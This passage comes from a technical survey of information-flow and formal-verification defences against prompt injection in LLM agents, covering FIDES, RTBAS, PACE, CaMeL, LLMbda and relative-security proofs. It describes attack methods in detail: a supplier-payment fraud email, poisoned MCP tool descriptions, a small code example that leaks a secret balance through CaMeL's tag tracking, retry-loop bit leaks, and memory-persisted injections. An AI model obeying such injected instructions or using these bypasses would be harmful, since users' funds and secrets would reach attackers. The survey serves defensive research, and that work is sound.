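| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
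| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With the checks on, the ordinary agent completed at most half as many tasks as it did without them in every area except travel. The checks allowed many travel tools to run on untrusted data as long as no secrets leaked, so label explosion did little harm there.

### Hiding untrusted values from the planner

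FIDES keeps the context trusted by withholding less trusted data from the model. When a tool returns a result, the software compares each field's label with the context's label. If a field would make the context less trusted, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the software fills in the value, with its label, just before the call. An assistant can forward three emails to a colleague this way without the planning model reading any of them.

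Many tasks depend on the content of the emails. For these, FIDES has a second, quarantined model that can read a variable but cannot call tools. Its answer goes into another variable, which keeps the untrusted label. If the planner needs the answer to choose its next step, it can open the variable, but its context then takes on that label.

The planner can reduce this drawback by requiring answers in a fixed form, such as yes or no. FIDES records the form as part of the label, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block an untrusted paragraph. For example, the planner can check whether any email requests a meeting, receive only the yes or no, and then have the quarantined model extract the details for the calendar tool.

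With policy checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent under the same checks. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the advantage was 16 percentage points. GPT-4o often confused variable names or opened data it didn't need, so some of the lost usefulness comes from an old model's mistakes. Other failures were by design, because several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

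Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without checks, 21 against FIDES without checks, and none against either with checks. Hiding data therefore stopped most of these attacks, but only the checks stopped all of them. The test conditions made zero easier to reach. The labels marked a field as untrusted if AgentDojo had an attack that used it, and nobody deploying a real agent has a list of the fields attackers will use. The researchers also reviewed the benchmark's verdicts by hand and excluded some attacks that only changed text, because they judged that these did not alter the agent's actions or leak secrets.

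That exclusion matters for the supplier fraud. The planner could ask the quarantined model for the supplier's current account number and pass the answer to the payment tool without reading the email. The context would still be labeled trusted, and the money would go to the fraudster. Only a policy that checks the label on the account number would stop the payment, and Costa and colleagues say their test policies do not check tool arguments.

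Untrusted data can also affect an action without appearing in it. Suppose the planner checks whether the supplier has emailed an invoice and, if so, pays a fixed fee to the account on record. Every argument to the payment call is trusted, yet whoever sent the email decided that the payment would happen. FIDES's formal guarantee excludes such implicit flows because Costa and colleagues judged that blocking them all would rule out too many legitimate tasks. *SPA* (2026) tracks them by adding a condition's label to every step that depends on that condition. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that an approach that ignores control flow is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, which fairly describes a language model's context.

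*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) measures both kinds of error. In its tests, FIDES missed 23 of 40 implicit flows and raised false alarms in 94 of 140 cases where no untrusted data had reached the action. NeuroTaint, the paper's own tracker, missed 3 and raised 1 false alarm on the same cases. But NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 cases in which several sources covered the same topic, compared with 9 for FIDES. The same team built both the test and NeuroTaint, so the comparison should be repeated independently.

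### Keeping only the labels that mattered

FIDES hides untrusted text before anyone knows whether the model will need it. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more permissive approach, which lets the text in, finds out which parts affected the output, and drops the labels of the rest. The method looks for a smaller set of inputs that produces a comparable answer and has a less restrictive label. It then generates the answer again from only those inputs, so the omitted text cannot directly affect the new version.

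In a test on an agent, Siddiqui and colleagues' method produced a less restrictive label than a baseline that used the model's introspection to predict the label in more than 85% of cases. Less restrictive labels are more useful, but this figure does not measure how many attacks the method would stop. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), who developed a competing method, estimate in *RTBAS* that the search takes 16 to 64 extra model calls with a typical set of four to six security levels.

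RTBAS, by Zhong and colleagues, makes the selection before the agent acts. It divides the context into labelled regions, and a screener picks the ones the next step needs. RTBAS joins the labels of those regions, masks every region whose label is more restrictive than the joined label, and gives the model the rest. If the policy does not accept the joined label for the proposed call, RTBAS asks the user to confirm the call.

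In the supplier case, a good screener would select the fraudster's email only if the payment required it. If the account on record is enough, the screener hides the email and the payment can proceed. If the screener does select the email, the system treats the payment as untrusted and asks the owner about it.

If a screener wrongly removes a region, the agent becomes less useful but not directly less safe, because the model cannot copy an account number it never receives. However, the screener still reads the hostile text, so an attacker might influence what it removes.

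Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that identifies the relevant regions. The other runs a small open model over the text, measures how much attention each region receives, and feeds those scores to a classifier. The classifier was trained on only 40 test cases and was right 81% of the time on new data.

In 629 test cases on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policy. Utility under attack fell by less than 1% with the language-model screener and by 3% with the attention screener. Without attacks, it fell by 10% and 7.4%, respectively. The Slack tasks were affected most, with only 22% and 33% completed, because many require the agent to act on what it reads on an untrusted website. The test had no users to confirm calls, so the software skipped every call that needed confirmation. With real users, some of those tasks could have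 been completed. On the banking tasks, RTBAS roughly doubled the price and running time per task, from about 1.5 cents and 4.4 seconds to about 3 cents and 9 seconds.

*GIF* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no judgement with a measurement. It makes small changes to the embeddings of a stretch of input and measures how far the model's output distribution shifts. A large shift means a lot of information flowed from that input to the output, and the policy can intervene when the flow exceeds a threshold. This could distinguish an email that supplied the account number from one that happened to be in the context. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and very little information from an input can be enough to get a payment approved.

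### Checking origin and authority together

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines each tool call just before it runs, without changing the model's context. It freezes the call's arguments and compares them with values from earlier in the session, then uses the matches to build a graph of where each value came from. If a path leads from an untrusted source to a dangerous effect, PACE looks for the smallest intervention that would break the path, which in practice usually means blocking the call.

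PACE also checks authority. It works out a limited permission from the user's authenticated request, with limits on details such as the purpose, resource and budget. It then checks every effect of the call against that permission. Text the model writes cannot create or widen the permission.

Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three recent models: gpt-5.6-luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-27B. PACE cut the success rate of the strongest group of AgentDojo attacks from 48–100% to 0–8%. Across the full benchmarks, utility fell by at most three percentage points. They also ran a search that adapted its attacks to the defence, which succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without PACE and on none with it. That test covered only 30 targets on one model, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate against PACE extends to 11.4%.

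These results are weaker evidence for origin tracking than they first appear. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues switched the parts of PACE on and off. Origin tracking alone stopped every AgentDojo attack but reduced utility from 76.8% to 13.6%. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, it reduced utility from 66.7% to zero. The tracker proposed a cut in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded AgentDyn calls (88%), another case of label explosion. The authority check alone also stopped every AgentDojo attack and kept utility at 64.6%. PACE recovered much of the lost utility by letting the authority check restore calls that the tracker had blocked, but the complete system still reached only 33.3% on AgentDyn in this experiment, half of what the undefended agent achieved.

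Because of that override, the full guarantee does not cover the version of PACE that Li and colleagues tested. Their proofs apply to a strict version, in which every call that runs must respect the cut, but the tested version can restore a blocked call. The guarantee also covers only the paths that PACE can represent. If the model rewrites a piece of text, PACE may lose track of where it came from.

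For the supplier payment, the authority check can't rely on the instruction alone, because "Pay the invoices due this week" doesn't contain an account number. The number must come from somewhere else, and a list of approved suppliers would be a much better source than the email.

Results also depend heavily on who sets a system up. When Li and colleagues ran FIDES on WASP, a benchmark for web agents, the strongest attacks succeeded between 24% and 40% of the time, compared with 5% to 19% for an agent with no defence. Costa and colleagues, by contrast, reported a success rate of zero on AgentDojo. Different labels and policies could explain the discrepancy, and a company installing one of these systems would have to write its own.

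### Who assigns the first label

All these systems start from labels that someone else supplied. Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions as trusted. The earlier *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) also treats tool descriptions and configurations as trusted. In *SoK*, Dehghantanha (2026) excludes even the user's input from the trusted computing base.

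Treating the user's text as trusted fails when the user pastes in text someone else wrote. A similar failure occurred when RTBAS was tested on AgentDojo. In one case, the injection was inside text that carried the user's trusted label, so the system did not track it. An interface could give pasted text a separate, less trusted label, but users sometimes paste text, such as a colleague's instructions for setting up a program, because they want the agent to follow it.

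Developers may also forget to label the output of a tool they add. RTBAS treats a region with no label as trusted and public, so it would trust whatever the tool returns, including text written by strangers. PACE instead refuses any call whose operation or arguments lack a declared description. This is safer, but each omission breaks a feature, and a developer in a hurry may fix it with a careless declaration.

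A label on a whole email is also too coarse. Zhong and colleagues suggest labelling the subject and body as untrusted but the sender's address as trusted, because its format is strict. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate sender addresses. Authentication would expose an email that falsely claims to come from the supplier's domain, but not one sent by a fraudster who has registered a similar domain or broken into the supplier's mailbox.

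Data can also lose its labels when it passes through a tool. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that sends its own user a message containing private data, then reads it back with a tool that marks all sent messages as public. An integrity label could be lost the same way if the assistant copied the fraudster's account number into an address book whose entries the software always treats as the owner's. To prevent this, labels would have to stay with records when tools store them and read them back.

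### Tool descriptions that carry instructions

Tool descriptions are harder to label than email because the agent is supposed to follow them, even though strangers write many of them. The same is true of downloadable skills and of the instruction files in a software project that tell a coding agent how to build and test it.

In MCP tool poisoning, an attacker puts hostile instructions in a tool's description. The description enters the context when the agent loads its tools, so it can affect the agent's use of other tools even if the agent never calls the poisoned one. For example, an invoice reader's description could say that payments to a particular supplier must now go through a certain account.

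An attacker can manipulate an agent without writing a command. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that tool descriptions often contain example calls, and a false example can lead the agent to copy a malicious argument into its own call. On MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, Li and colleagues found that the strongest attacks succeeded 33%, 57% and 87% of the time on their three undefended models. The PACE defense reduced each rate to under 3%.

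Labels alone do not solve the problem of poisoned tool descriptions. In Costa and colleagues' scheme, the label of a model's output includes the labels of the tool descriptions the model read. If one description is untrusted, every output is untrusted from the first step, and the agent cannot take any consequential action. Labeling all descriptions as trusted avoids this, but then a poisoned description passes every check.

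The usual alternative is to review tools and skills before installing them, but Li and colleagues prove a limit on this. They consider a skill whose code always calls the same email function, with plain-language instructions for what the model should write in the message. The instructions specify a fixed template in the harmless version and direct the model to copy a password from its context in the hostile one. The code and interface are identical, so a review limited to those must give both versions the same verdict. If the review never wrongly removes a safeguard, it must also keep the safeguard for the harmless version.

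A reviewer who reads the instructions might notice the difference, but a reviewer that is a language model may follow the hostile instructions, as injection detectors sometimes do. The theorem applies only where the two versions can't be told apart from the evidence, so it is a reason to continue checks at run time, but not a reason to skip review.

### Tools that change after approval

Approval at installation also doesn't cover later versions. The operator of a remote MCP server can change the description it sends to the agent's software, and a user who approved the old description may never see the new one.

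In the best-known case of a tool becoming malicious, the attack was in the tool's code. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes the package postmark-mcp as the first malicious MCP server that researchers caught in the wild. Its publisher built a good reputation by releasing fifteen clean versions, then added one line that sent data out, which a review of the earlier versions could not have caught.

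Web browsers partly solve a similar problem by letting a web page include a fingerprint of each outside script it uses. The browser refuses to run a script that has changed since the page's developer approved it. Agent software could likewise store a fingerprint of each approved tool definition and ask for a new review when the definition changes. This would catch a changed description, but not a change to the code behind it. The software can also fingerprint the code if the tool runs on the user's own machine, but not if it runs on someone else's server, where the user cannot see the code.

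Signed definitions would add evidence of who wrote them. The publisher uses a private key to compute a signature from the text of the definition, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that someone who held the private key signed the text and that nobody has altered it since. If the user also has good reason to believe the key belongs to a particular company, the user knows who wrote the definition.

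The signature does not prove that the author is honest, that the description is harmless, or that the code does what the description says. The publisher of postmark-mcp could have signed all sixteen versions with the same key. A thief who stole the signing key could also produce valid signatures. In March 2026, an automated attack program stole a different kind of credential, the publishing token for LiteLLM, and used it to release two versions with a backdoor. Many agent frameworks depend on LiteLLM, and Help Net Security reports nearly 47,000 downloads in three hours.

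*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation from an authenticated maintainer might justify narrower labels or more permissive policies with a carefully limited scope. Labels that record which company wrote a tool description, instead of marking it trusted or untrusted, fit this idea well. The policy can then let a company influence how the agent formats a call to that company's invoice tool, but not which account receives a payment. However, the model reads all the descriptions together, so the system still cannot tell which company's text influenced a given argument.

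### Who may raise a label

According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), agents would soon be unable to do much if labels could only become more restrictive, so some untrusted data has to become trusted. Endorsement is a trusted party's deliberate decision to raise the trust level of data from an untrusted source. The matching decision to release a secret is called declassification.

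The planning model cannot endorse an account number based on the email that contains it, because its judgement would depend on untrusted text. The evidence has to come from a source the sender does not control, such as a call to the supplier's known phone number or a contract that both sides signed. The owner would then endorse that account number for that supplier only and leave the rest of the email untrusted.

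FIDES allows a form of endorsement that needs no human review, because its policies can accept untrusted answers in a fixed form. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, too little to contain an injected command, but an attacker who controls that answer can still trigger a payment if the question is whether to pay. A choice among $k$ options carries $\log_2 k$ bits, and the bits add up across answers. A planner that asks 20 yes-or-no questions about the same email can end up in any of $2^{20}$ states, more than a million. The policy should therefore limit how many of these answers the planner may use and which actions may depend on them.

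RTBAS lets the user confirm a call that the labels would otherwise block. The main risk is that people who see too many requests stop reading them. In a test on 37 invented shopping, payment and flight-booking tasks, Zhong and colleagues found unnecessary requests in 8% of cases with the language-model screener, compared with 30% for a system that asks about every call. The agent completed 83% of the tasks if the user approved every request but only 40% if the user refused them all, so users have a strong incentive to approve.

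The content of an approval request matters as much as its frequency. Suppose the request shows only the supplier's name and the amount. Both are correct, so the owner approves, and the software records the owner's endorsement of an account number the owner never saw. A better request would show the new number beside the old one, along with its source, an email received on Tuesday. The owner could then decide whether to call the supplier to check. The labels already contain that information.

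## Proving that an agent stays within bounds

A proof can show that a defence works against every email anyone could write, not just the attacks used in a test. The owner of an assistant that can make payments would want that guarantee. Programmers have produced such proofs for ordinary software, including a C compiler and a cryptographic library. They write a specification of exactly what the program must do for each input, then show by reasoning about the code that it always does so.

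### Why nobody can verify the model itself

A language model has no such specification. "Follow only the owner's instructions" is too vague to prove, because the right response to a stranger's text depends on what the owner wants, as the linked GitLab issue showed. The range of inputs is also open-ended, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ different texts of 1,000 tokens. A proof can cover unlimited inputs, as a short argument about a sorting program's loop does for every possible list. But a model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and nobody has found a comparable argument about those. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) note in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that researchers still can't reliably protect image classifiers from doctored images after more than a decade of work.

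Testing doesn't fill the gap. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model obeys a hostile text $x$, and let $B$ be a benchmark's collection of attacks. The benchmark estimates the average on the left below, while an attacker looks for the maximum on the right:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}[p(x)] \;\le\; \max_x p(x)$$

A model's average probability of failure across inputs can be near zero even when the maximum is near one. If the safety of the owner's money depends on the model's judgement, the trusted computing base contains a probabilistic part, and an attacker can influence how often it fails. Engineers build reliable systems from parts that occasionally fail, such as hard disks, but disk failures aren't normally caused by an attacker.

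Dehghantanha includes the model's weights and system prompt in the trusted computing base, yet advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction it receives. These positions are compatible if trusting the weights means only assuming that nobody has tampered with them. Security then has to come from something other than the model's judgement.

Researchers therefore assume that the model obeys hostile text and try instead to prove that the software around it limits the damage. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues believe that careful design may secure a whole system against prompt injection even if the model remains vulnerable.

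### A plan written before the email arrives

One way to limit the damage is to choose the tool calls before the model reads anything a stranger wrote. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model turns the owner's request into a fixed list of calls, which ordinary software then carries out. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user wants to send today's schedule to their boss, so the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a call or change the recipient, but it can change the text of the message.

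In the dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans the tool calls and handles untrusted values only as named variables, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. FIDES uses a version of this pattern.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, turns the plan into a computer program. For the request to pay this week's invoices, the privileged model might write something like this:

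```
emails  = search_mail("invoice due this week")
invoice = ask_quarantined("payee, account and amount?", emails)
pay(invoice.payee, invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

*CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how the parts work together. The privileged model writes the program in a restricted form of Python, using only the trusted request. An interpreter runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. At the second line, it calls the quarantined model like any other function and gets back a structured answer. The interpreter tags every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short Python function that checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

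CaMeL shares a weakness with FIDES. If the search returns the fraudster's email, the program above pays the fraudster even though its code is unchanged, because the plan fixes which calls run but takes the account number from the email. Only a policy that checks the number's tags can stop the payment, and writing that policy for the payment tool is a separate problem.

A plan can also give control back to the attacker. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL without its policy checks on a task that required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop that read each instruction in the file and called the matching tool. The plan was fixed before the agent read the file, as the pattern requires, but it told the agent to follow whatever instructions the file contained. Attacks succeeded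 in two runs.

### What the protection costs

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, three times each, with and without its policy checks. They then repeated the tasks with planted attacks, but some of those runs did not finish. The table combines their figures for all the attack runs that finished.

| CaMeL's policy checks | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
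|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

With the policy checks off, CaMeL still has the fixed plan and the quarantined model, which account for most of the protection here. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attack needed a tool call or file read that the plan for the task would never contain. Turning the checks on stopped the few attacks that these two features missed, but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. The intervals around these completion rates extend more than 20 percentage points either way. The attacks came with the benchmark, so a determined attacker might do better against CaMeL with or without the checks.

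The loss of usefulness doesn't seem unique to CaMeL. Garby and colleagues also report results for TypeGuard, which enforces similar policies through Haskell's type system. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 without policies and 8 of 21 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's developers argue that many of the failed tasks require data flows that no secure policy would allow.

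CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured token use on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and found that the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence. This was the highest overhead among the defences compared, which included the paper's own. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for a design based on CaMeL and 29.6 times for one based on FIDES. The FIDES version had a much higher overhead because it called the planner again at every step, with the full history, instead of once at the start.

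On a screen, the attacker can also interfere with what the agent sees. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes two attacks that worked despite the fixed plan, one with a fake cookie banner and the other with manipulated pixels. Extra checks by several models raised the token overhead to 6.57 times. These checks still could not reliably distinguish fake banners from real ones without making the agent less useful, and the pixel attack evaded them even at their strictest setting. The plan is secure as the design defines security, but a step such as "close the cookie banner" still depends on a model's probabilistic judgement of whether a picture is genuine.

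### Leaks that go around the tags

A side channel leaks information without putting it in any message, for instance through how long a program runs or whether it stops. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists side channels among three gaps in CaMeL, along with its assumption that the initial prompt is safe and the chance that an attacker manipulates the output. It warns that timing can leak secrets even if the data tags work, and suggests using methods from cryptographic software to make running time independent of secret inputs.

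Garby and colleagues found a leak inside CaMeL's tracking as well, based on an example that computer scientists have known since the 1970s. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a customer's secret balance exceeds some threshold. CaMeL would block a program that emailed the attacker directly from a branch that tests the balance. But the following version gets through:

```
rich = True
tmp  = True
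if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(attacker, "rich")
```

If the balance is high, the interpreter sets `tmp` to false and tags it as secret. It then skips the fourth line, so `rich` stays true and keeps its public tag, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, the interpreter skips the third line. `tmp` stays public, `rich` becomes false, and no email goes out. The attacker learns whether the balance is high from whether an email arrives. The tracking fails because it updates tags only on lines that run, so `rich` keeps its public tag even when its value depends on the secret through a skipped line.

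The loop that restarts CaMeL after an error can also leak secrets. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Leaking one bit is usually tolerable, but this loop is ordinary Python outside the part that CaMeL tracks, so it can leak another bit with each restart. Fourteen well-chosen attempts would be enough to find a four-digit code, because $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ is more than the code's 10,000 possible values.

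Errors like these two are easy to miss by inspection, and Debenedetti and colleagues themselves called formal treatment of the design a crucial direction for further work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also calls for a machine-checked proof, in which a small program verifies every step of the reasoning.

### Noninterference

The usual property to prove is noninterference. For secrets, it means that what an observer sees does not depend on them. Let $s$ be the secret data, $u$ the content an attacker supplies, and $\mathrm{Obs}(s,u)$ everything the attacker observes. Then

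$$\mathrm{Obs}(s_1,u) = \mathrm{Obs}(s_2,u) \quad \text{for all } s_1, s_2, u$$

The integrity version requires that trusted outputs do not depend on untrusted inputs. In the supplier case, the assistant would have to make the same payment whatever the emails said.

Language models complicate the definition because they give different outputs on different runs, and a monitor may stop some of those runs. Garby and colleagues therefore compare probability distributions. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ give the probabilities of each observable result for two different secrets. They may add up to less than 1, since some runs never finish. The two are compatible if a single distribution $\omega$, with total probability of at most 1, is at least as large as both for every result:

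$$\mu(q) \le \omega(q), \quad \nu(q) \le \omega(q), \quad \sum_q \omega(q) \le 1$$

For example, suppose with one secret the agent answers "yes" 90% of the time and stops the other 10%. With another secret, it answers "yes" 70% of the time, "no" 10%, and stops the other 20%. The larger of the two probabilities for each answer is 90% for "yes" and 10% for "no". These add up to 1, so the two distributions are compatible. The observer could still learn a little from the answers. Garby and colleagues prove that the statistical distance between the two answer distributions is at most the average of the two stopping probabilities, which is 15% here. If the agent always finishes, the distributions must be identical.

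They prove this property for LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. An LLMbda program can prompt a model, copy or clear the conversation, and run code that the model writes. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation. The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that the model generates during a run, and does not depend on how well the model resists attacks. If a branch that depends on a secret would alter the public conversation, the interpreter stops the program, which avoids the kind of leak found in CaMeL's tags.

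Garby and colleagues checked the proofs with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics. They also wrote the interpreter in Lean, so the theorems apply to the same program that calls the model in practice. As far as they know, no earlier agent software has this property. This matters because a proof about a simplified description of a system can miss bugs in the actual code. One bug they found in CaMeL was that inserting an untrusted value into text made it trusted.

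The guarantee still depends on the people who write the tools, who must label their results correctly and check labels before any sensitive action. The theorem also treats all data sources as part of the program, while real tools interact with a changing outside world.

Useful agents need exceptions too, so LLMbda lets a program endorse untrusted data. A further theorem shows that endorsement can't make secrets leak, whatever untrusted inputs the attacker chooses. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the endorsed value is safe to use, so if a program endorses the fraudster's account number, the payment goes through.

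Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda. It first practises its plan on invented data, so that it can fix errors without reading real data, and then runs the finished plan once. The model may include endorsements in the plan, but only before it sees any outside data. In testing with GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. However, Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so the two systems weren't equally strict.

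Two of 1,296 attack runs across three models succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. These attacks closely resemble the supplier fraud. Without endorsement, the agent blocked the attack but also failed genuine tasks of the same kind, and its completed runs with Qwen3.7-plus fell from 36 to 30. Garby and colleagues consider such attacks outside what information-flow control can solve, because the genuine and false files differ only in whether their contents are true.

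### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys strangers

Noninterference also rules out some agents that work as their owners intend. For example, an assistant might reply to any emailed meeting request with the owner's free times. The reply depends on the owner's calendar, which is secret, so a stranger can learn something about the calendar by sending a request. The owner could list the facts the assistant may release, but would have to write one for every task.

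Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proposes comparing the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if it lets an attacker tell apart only secrets that the reference agent would also let them tell apart. The idea comes from research on processors that save time by running instructions early. Attacks such as Spectre exploit the traces this leaves behind, and researchers ask whether the faster processor leaks anything that a step-by-step processor would not.

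To make this exact, let each run $r$ have secrets $\mathrm{Sec}(r)$, attacker inputs $\mathrm{Act}(r)$ and attacker observations $\mathrm{Obs}(r)$. Two runs leak a difference between secrets $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ if

$$\mathrm{Sec}(r_1)=\sigma_1,\; \mathrm{Sec}(r_2)=\sigma_2,\; \mathrm{Act}(r_1)=\mathrm{Act}(r_2),\; \mathrm{Obs}(r_1)\ne\mathrm{Obs}(r_2)$$

Relative security requires that, whenever two runs of the real agent let an attacker tell two secrets apart, two runs of the reference agent do so for the same secrets, starting from the same memory. The attacker may send the reference agent different input. Suppose an email tells the meeting assistant to send the owner's calendar, and the assistant obeys. The reference agent would ignore that email, but it would send the same calendar in reply to a genuine request. The injection has revealed nothing that the attacker couldn't have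 got by asking, so the assistant passes. If the email also makes the assistant send a password reset code, the assistant fails, because no email would make the reference agent send one.

Dongol points out a weakness in the definition. Suppose the plan lets a stranger guess a secret number and has the agent reply only "right" or "wrong". For any two possible numbers, some guess would get different replies. An injection that makes the agent reveal the whole number therefore counts as relatively secure, although an honest reply would reveal only one bit. A stricter version, uniform relative security, rules this out by fixing the reference agent's input before anyone knows the secrets.

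### A fence around the email

Dongol's simplest case is the Leaky Summariser. Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her private account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It can also fetch web pages, but this task doesn't require it. The email contains an injected instruction to fetch a page on the attacker's site with the account number in the address. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker's server receives the number. The reference agent never fetches anything, so the leak is entirely due to the injection.

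In the Fenced Summariser, the monitor withdraws permission to fetch pages when the agent reads the email. Dongol calls this withdrawal a fence. The model can still follow the email's instructions and try to fetch a page, but the monitor denies the call and the attacker sees nothing.

The plan must raise the fence before the first untrusted text arrives, or the monitor must raise it in the same step. If the plan reads the email and then a secret before raising the fence, the model can send the secret before the fence goes up. If the plan raises the fence after reading the email but before reading the secret, the model still has time to send private data it already had in memory.

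The fence theorem generalises this result. It applies if the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call when the agent first reads untrusted content, and never gives any of them back. Then every plan is relatively secure, however the model interprets hostile text, under three further conditions:

- Each injection the model obeys produces a single tool call, not a whole program.
- The moments at which the model obeys don't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's earlier decisions.
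- The run ends, or, if it can continue for ever, the model doesn't go on obeying injections without ever returning to the plan.

The result also holds only against an attacker who sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. Dongol calls this the event level.

The proof compares the real agent with the reference agent step by step. When the real agent carries out a step of the plan, the reference agent does the same. When the real model makes an injected call, the monitor denies it without changing its own state, and the reference agent waits. The attacker sees the same sequence of messages from both agents. Because each real run matches one reference run, the stricter uniform property also follows.

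A fence can prevent an agent from doing its task. For example, an assistant that must reply to an email after reading it can't do so if the fence blocks sending mail. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent has the same monitor and can't reply either. An agent whose monitor denies every call is perfectly secure by this definition, so a separate test is needed to check that the agent can still do its job.

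Agents can get tools back after the model starts a fresh session with nothing untrusted in its context. For the invoices, one session could extract the amount and a later one could pay it to the account on record. But long-term memory can carry untrusted content into the new session. Dongol models SpAIware, a reported attack on ChatGPT in which a web page made the assistant save an instruction to its memory. The software loaded that memory into every later conversation, where the instruction made ChatGPT leak the user's messages through image addresses. In the model, loading the memory counts as part of starting the session, so the fence still allows image fetching and the agent leaks. The theorem applies again if the monitor treats the memory as untrusted content and raises the fence when the memory loads. This makes the assistant safer, but it can't use the fenced tools after loading its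 memory.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

Approvals can let an agent act after it has read untrusted text. In Dongol's Tool Approval case, the agent reads an email and Alice approves a reply, so the monitor allows one use of the mail tool. After Alice approves, but before the plan sends her reply, the model follows an instruction in the email to send private data. The monitor allows the call because it checks only which tool the agent uses. The call sends the private data and uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks Alice's reply.

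In Call Approval, Alice approves the exact contents of the call, so the monitor denies the injected message unless it matches her reply word for word. If it matches, the attacker receives the message Alice had already approved. Dongol proves that this is secure at the event level for every injected attempt to send mail, provided the model doesn't keep obeying forever.

An attacker who can time replies can still learn whether the private data equals Alice's reply, because if it does, the injected message goes out one step before the planned one would have. This reveals almost nothing about most private data, since the attacker tests only one possible value at a time. It matters more if there are few possible values and the attacker can try repeatedly.

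For the supplier payment, approving the exact account number is similarly better than approving one payment. However, the proof assumes that Alice decides correctly. If the plan shows her the fraudster's account and she approves it, the monitor will allow the payment.

Dongol worked through 25 cases like these and checked the proofs in Isabelle/HOL, another program for verifying mathematics. Some of the results concern simplified versions of known defences, such as CaMeL's tags. The simplified tags prevent a quarantined model from passing private notes to an outsider, but only by blocking the honest reply too. They also allow a plan that sends "1" or "0" depending on the quarantined model's answer. Each digit is public, but the choice between them can reveal a private note. Dongol leaves CaMeL's strict mode, which is designed to close this gap, for later work.

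### What the theorems leave out

The theorems apply only to software that meets their assumptions. The model must reach every tool and every untrusted source through the monitor, refused calls must have no effect that an attacker can see, and showing an answer to the user must not send anything out. Copilot did not meet the last condition in EchoLeak, because the employee's software contacted a web address to display the answer. Restricting Copilot's tools would not have stopped that request.

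Relative security also concerns only secrets, so it doesn't cover harmful actions that leak nothing, such as the supplier fraud. A fence that covers payments would deny an injected payment call, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the remaining payments are correct. The plan itself may make a payment with an account number that the fraudster supplied. Integrity noninterference covers this if the payment tool accepts only trusted arguments, but then the assistant must also refuse genuine changes of account.

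Dongol also excludes planner errors. If the privileged model misinterprets the owner's request and plans to pay every invoice twice, the reference agent does the same, so the comparison shows no error. LLMbda's theorems do cover code that a bad planner writes, but they guarantee only that the code can't get around the labels.

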